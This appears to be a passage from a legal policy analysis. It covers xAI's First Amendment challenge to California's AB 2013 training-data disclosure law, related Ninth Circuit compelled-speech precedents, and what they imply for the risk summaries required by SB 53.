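xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company makes three main arguments. It says the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. It also says the law is too vague, because, as Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* explains, it gives no guidance on how much detail developers must provide.

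In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, but warned that xAI might later have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which heard the appeal on 18 November and had not ruled as of 28 November. Until it does, developers still have to publish their summaries.

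According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer at the hearing where the state's power to demand information ends. The state's lawyers have told the court that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal.

This defence is sensible, but it could weaken the law even if it succeeds. If California persuades the judges that a few general sentences are enough, it will find it harder to penalise a company later for publishing only that.

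### When can a state make a company speak?

American courts treat a duty to publish as a regulation of speech. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, whether such a law survives often depends on which of three tests a court applies:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
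- Under the most lenient test, named after the case *Zauderer*, the state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. Most laws pass.

Judge Bernal chose the intermediate test for AB 2013. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare models on the market. He was also inclined to see them as factual and uncontroversial. But he doubted that the lenient test applied, because the Supreme Court has used it only in cases about misleading advertising.

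The most important precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), in which Elon Musk's social media company challenged AB 587, a California law. The law required large platforms to report to the Attorney General twice a year on whether and how they defined six kinds of content, including hate speech, disinformation and harassment. They also had to give detailed statistics on the posts they had flagged. A platform that left out or misrepresented required information could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day.

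A lower court had upheld the law under the lenient test, reasoning that platforms only had to describe their existing policies and could choose not to use the state's categories. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith that the reports on those categories were not commercial speech and that the law would probably fail strict scrutiny because it was not narrowly tailored to the goal of transparency.

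The ruling did not cover the duty to post terms of service publicly, which X Corp. had not appealed, and it did not decide whether the state could still require platforms to describe how they enforce those terms. The court suggested that California could ask whether a platform moderates certain kinds of speech without making the platform define them. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that this gives legislators little guidance, because the judges acknowledged that even these narrower versions might be unconstitutional.

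A second dispute is closer to SB 53 because it concerns risk reports. California's SB 261 required thousands of companies to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change by 1 January 2026. The US Chamber of Commerce and other plaintiffs argued that the law compelled companies to speak on controversial matters. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended the law while it considered the appeal (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted*, 2025).

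The court did not suspend SB 253, a companion law that requires companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting* suggests that the judges saw a greater threat to free speech in making companies describe their risks than in making them report measured quantities. According to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument*, the judges again discussed the difference between standardised data and a company's own judgement at a hearing in January 2026.

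The table adds two more Ninth Circuit cases that Sokhansanj and Arnold discuss.

| Rule | What companies had to publish or report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about phone radiation | A notice that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal guidelines | Upheld in 2019 |
| AB 587 | Whether and how a platform defines six kinds of content | Court ordered the state not to enforce it, 2024 |
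| Reports on risks to children online | How a service might expose children to harm, and what the company does about it | Blocked under strict scrutiny |
| SB 261 | A narrative about financial risks from climate change | Suspended during the appeal, November 2025 |
| SB 253 | Measured or calculated emissions | Not suspended |
| AB 2013 | A high-level summary of training data | In force; appeal undecided as of 28 November 2026 |

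### What the cases mean for SB 53

Parts of SB 53 look legally safe. A model's release date and supported languages are plain facts about a product. The results of a particular test are mostly factual too, though companies can dispute what they mean. Frameworks describe a company's existing policies, and the Ninth Circuit has suggested that a state may be able to require such descriptions.

The summary of catastrophic-risk assessments is more exposed to legal challenge. Like the reports on children, it requires a company to judge how its product might cause harm and explain what it is doing to prevent that. Experts also disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control, and in the Ninth Circuit scientific disagreement can be enough to make a disclosure "controversial". Judges there struck down compulsory cancer warnings about the chemicals glyphosate and acrylamide for that reason.

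California could answer that SB 53, unlike a required cancer warning, lets a company state its own conclusion about whether its model is safe. That may not be a complete defence, because AB 587 did not tell platforms how to define hate speech either. The state's better argument is that the rules on platforms and children's services affected how companies treat other people's speech. Testing whether a model can help make a weapon raises that concern much less directly.

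The link to customers may be a bigger problem for SB 53. California argues that AB 2013 gives consumers facts that help them choose between products, and calls this "classic commercial speech" in a brief quoted by MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). That argument is harder to make for SB 53, whose main purpose is to protect the public, including people who never use the product. A court that thinks commercial speech must help a buyer might apply strict scrutiny to the risk summaries.

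xAI's lawsuit does not challenge SB 53, but a broad ruling could still endanger it. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts see a threat to the New York and Illinois laws as well. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for suing. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that filed a brief supporting California, worries that the laws could end up "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably". He nevertheless expects the courts to favour the state, and a spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation put xAI's chance of winning at "probably pretty low".

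The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) defends mandatory disclosure laws on free-speech grounds. The institute, which specialises in the First Amendment, argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about AI. It says courts should be lenient towards laws that add accurate information about commercial products, as long as they don't unduly burden speech.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. For SB 53, this could mean requiring each company to list the tests it ran, the scores, the dates and the names of any outside evaluators. This list would be easier to defend in court than a general account of risk, and harder to fill with boilerplate. But it would be useful only if the tests were meaningful, and a score on a biology test doesn't show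 whether a model is safe to release. Someone still has to make that judgement, and the more precisely a state tells a company how to explain it, the more likely the company is to have grounds to sue.
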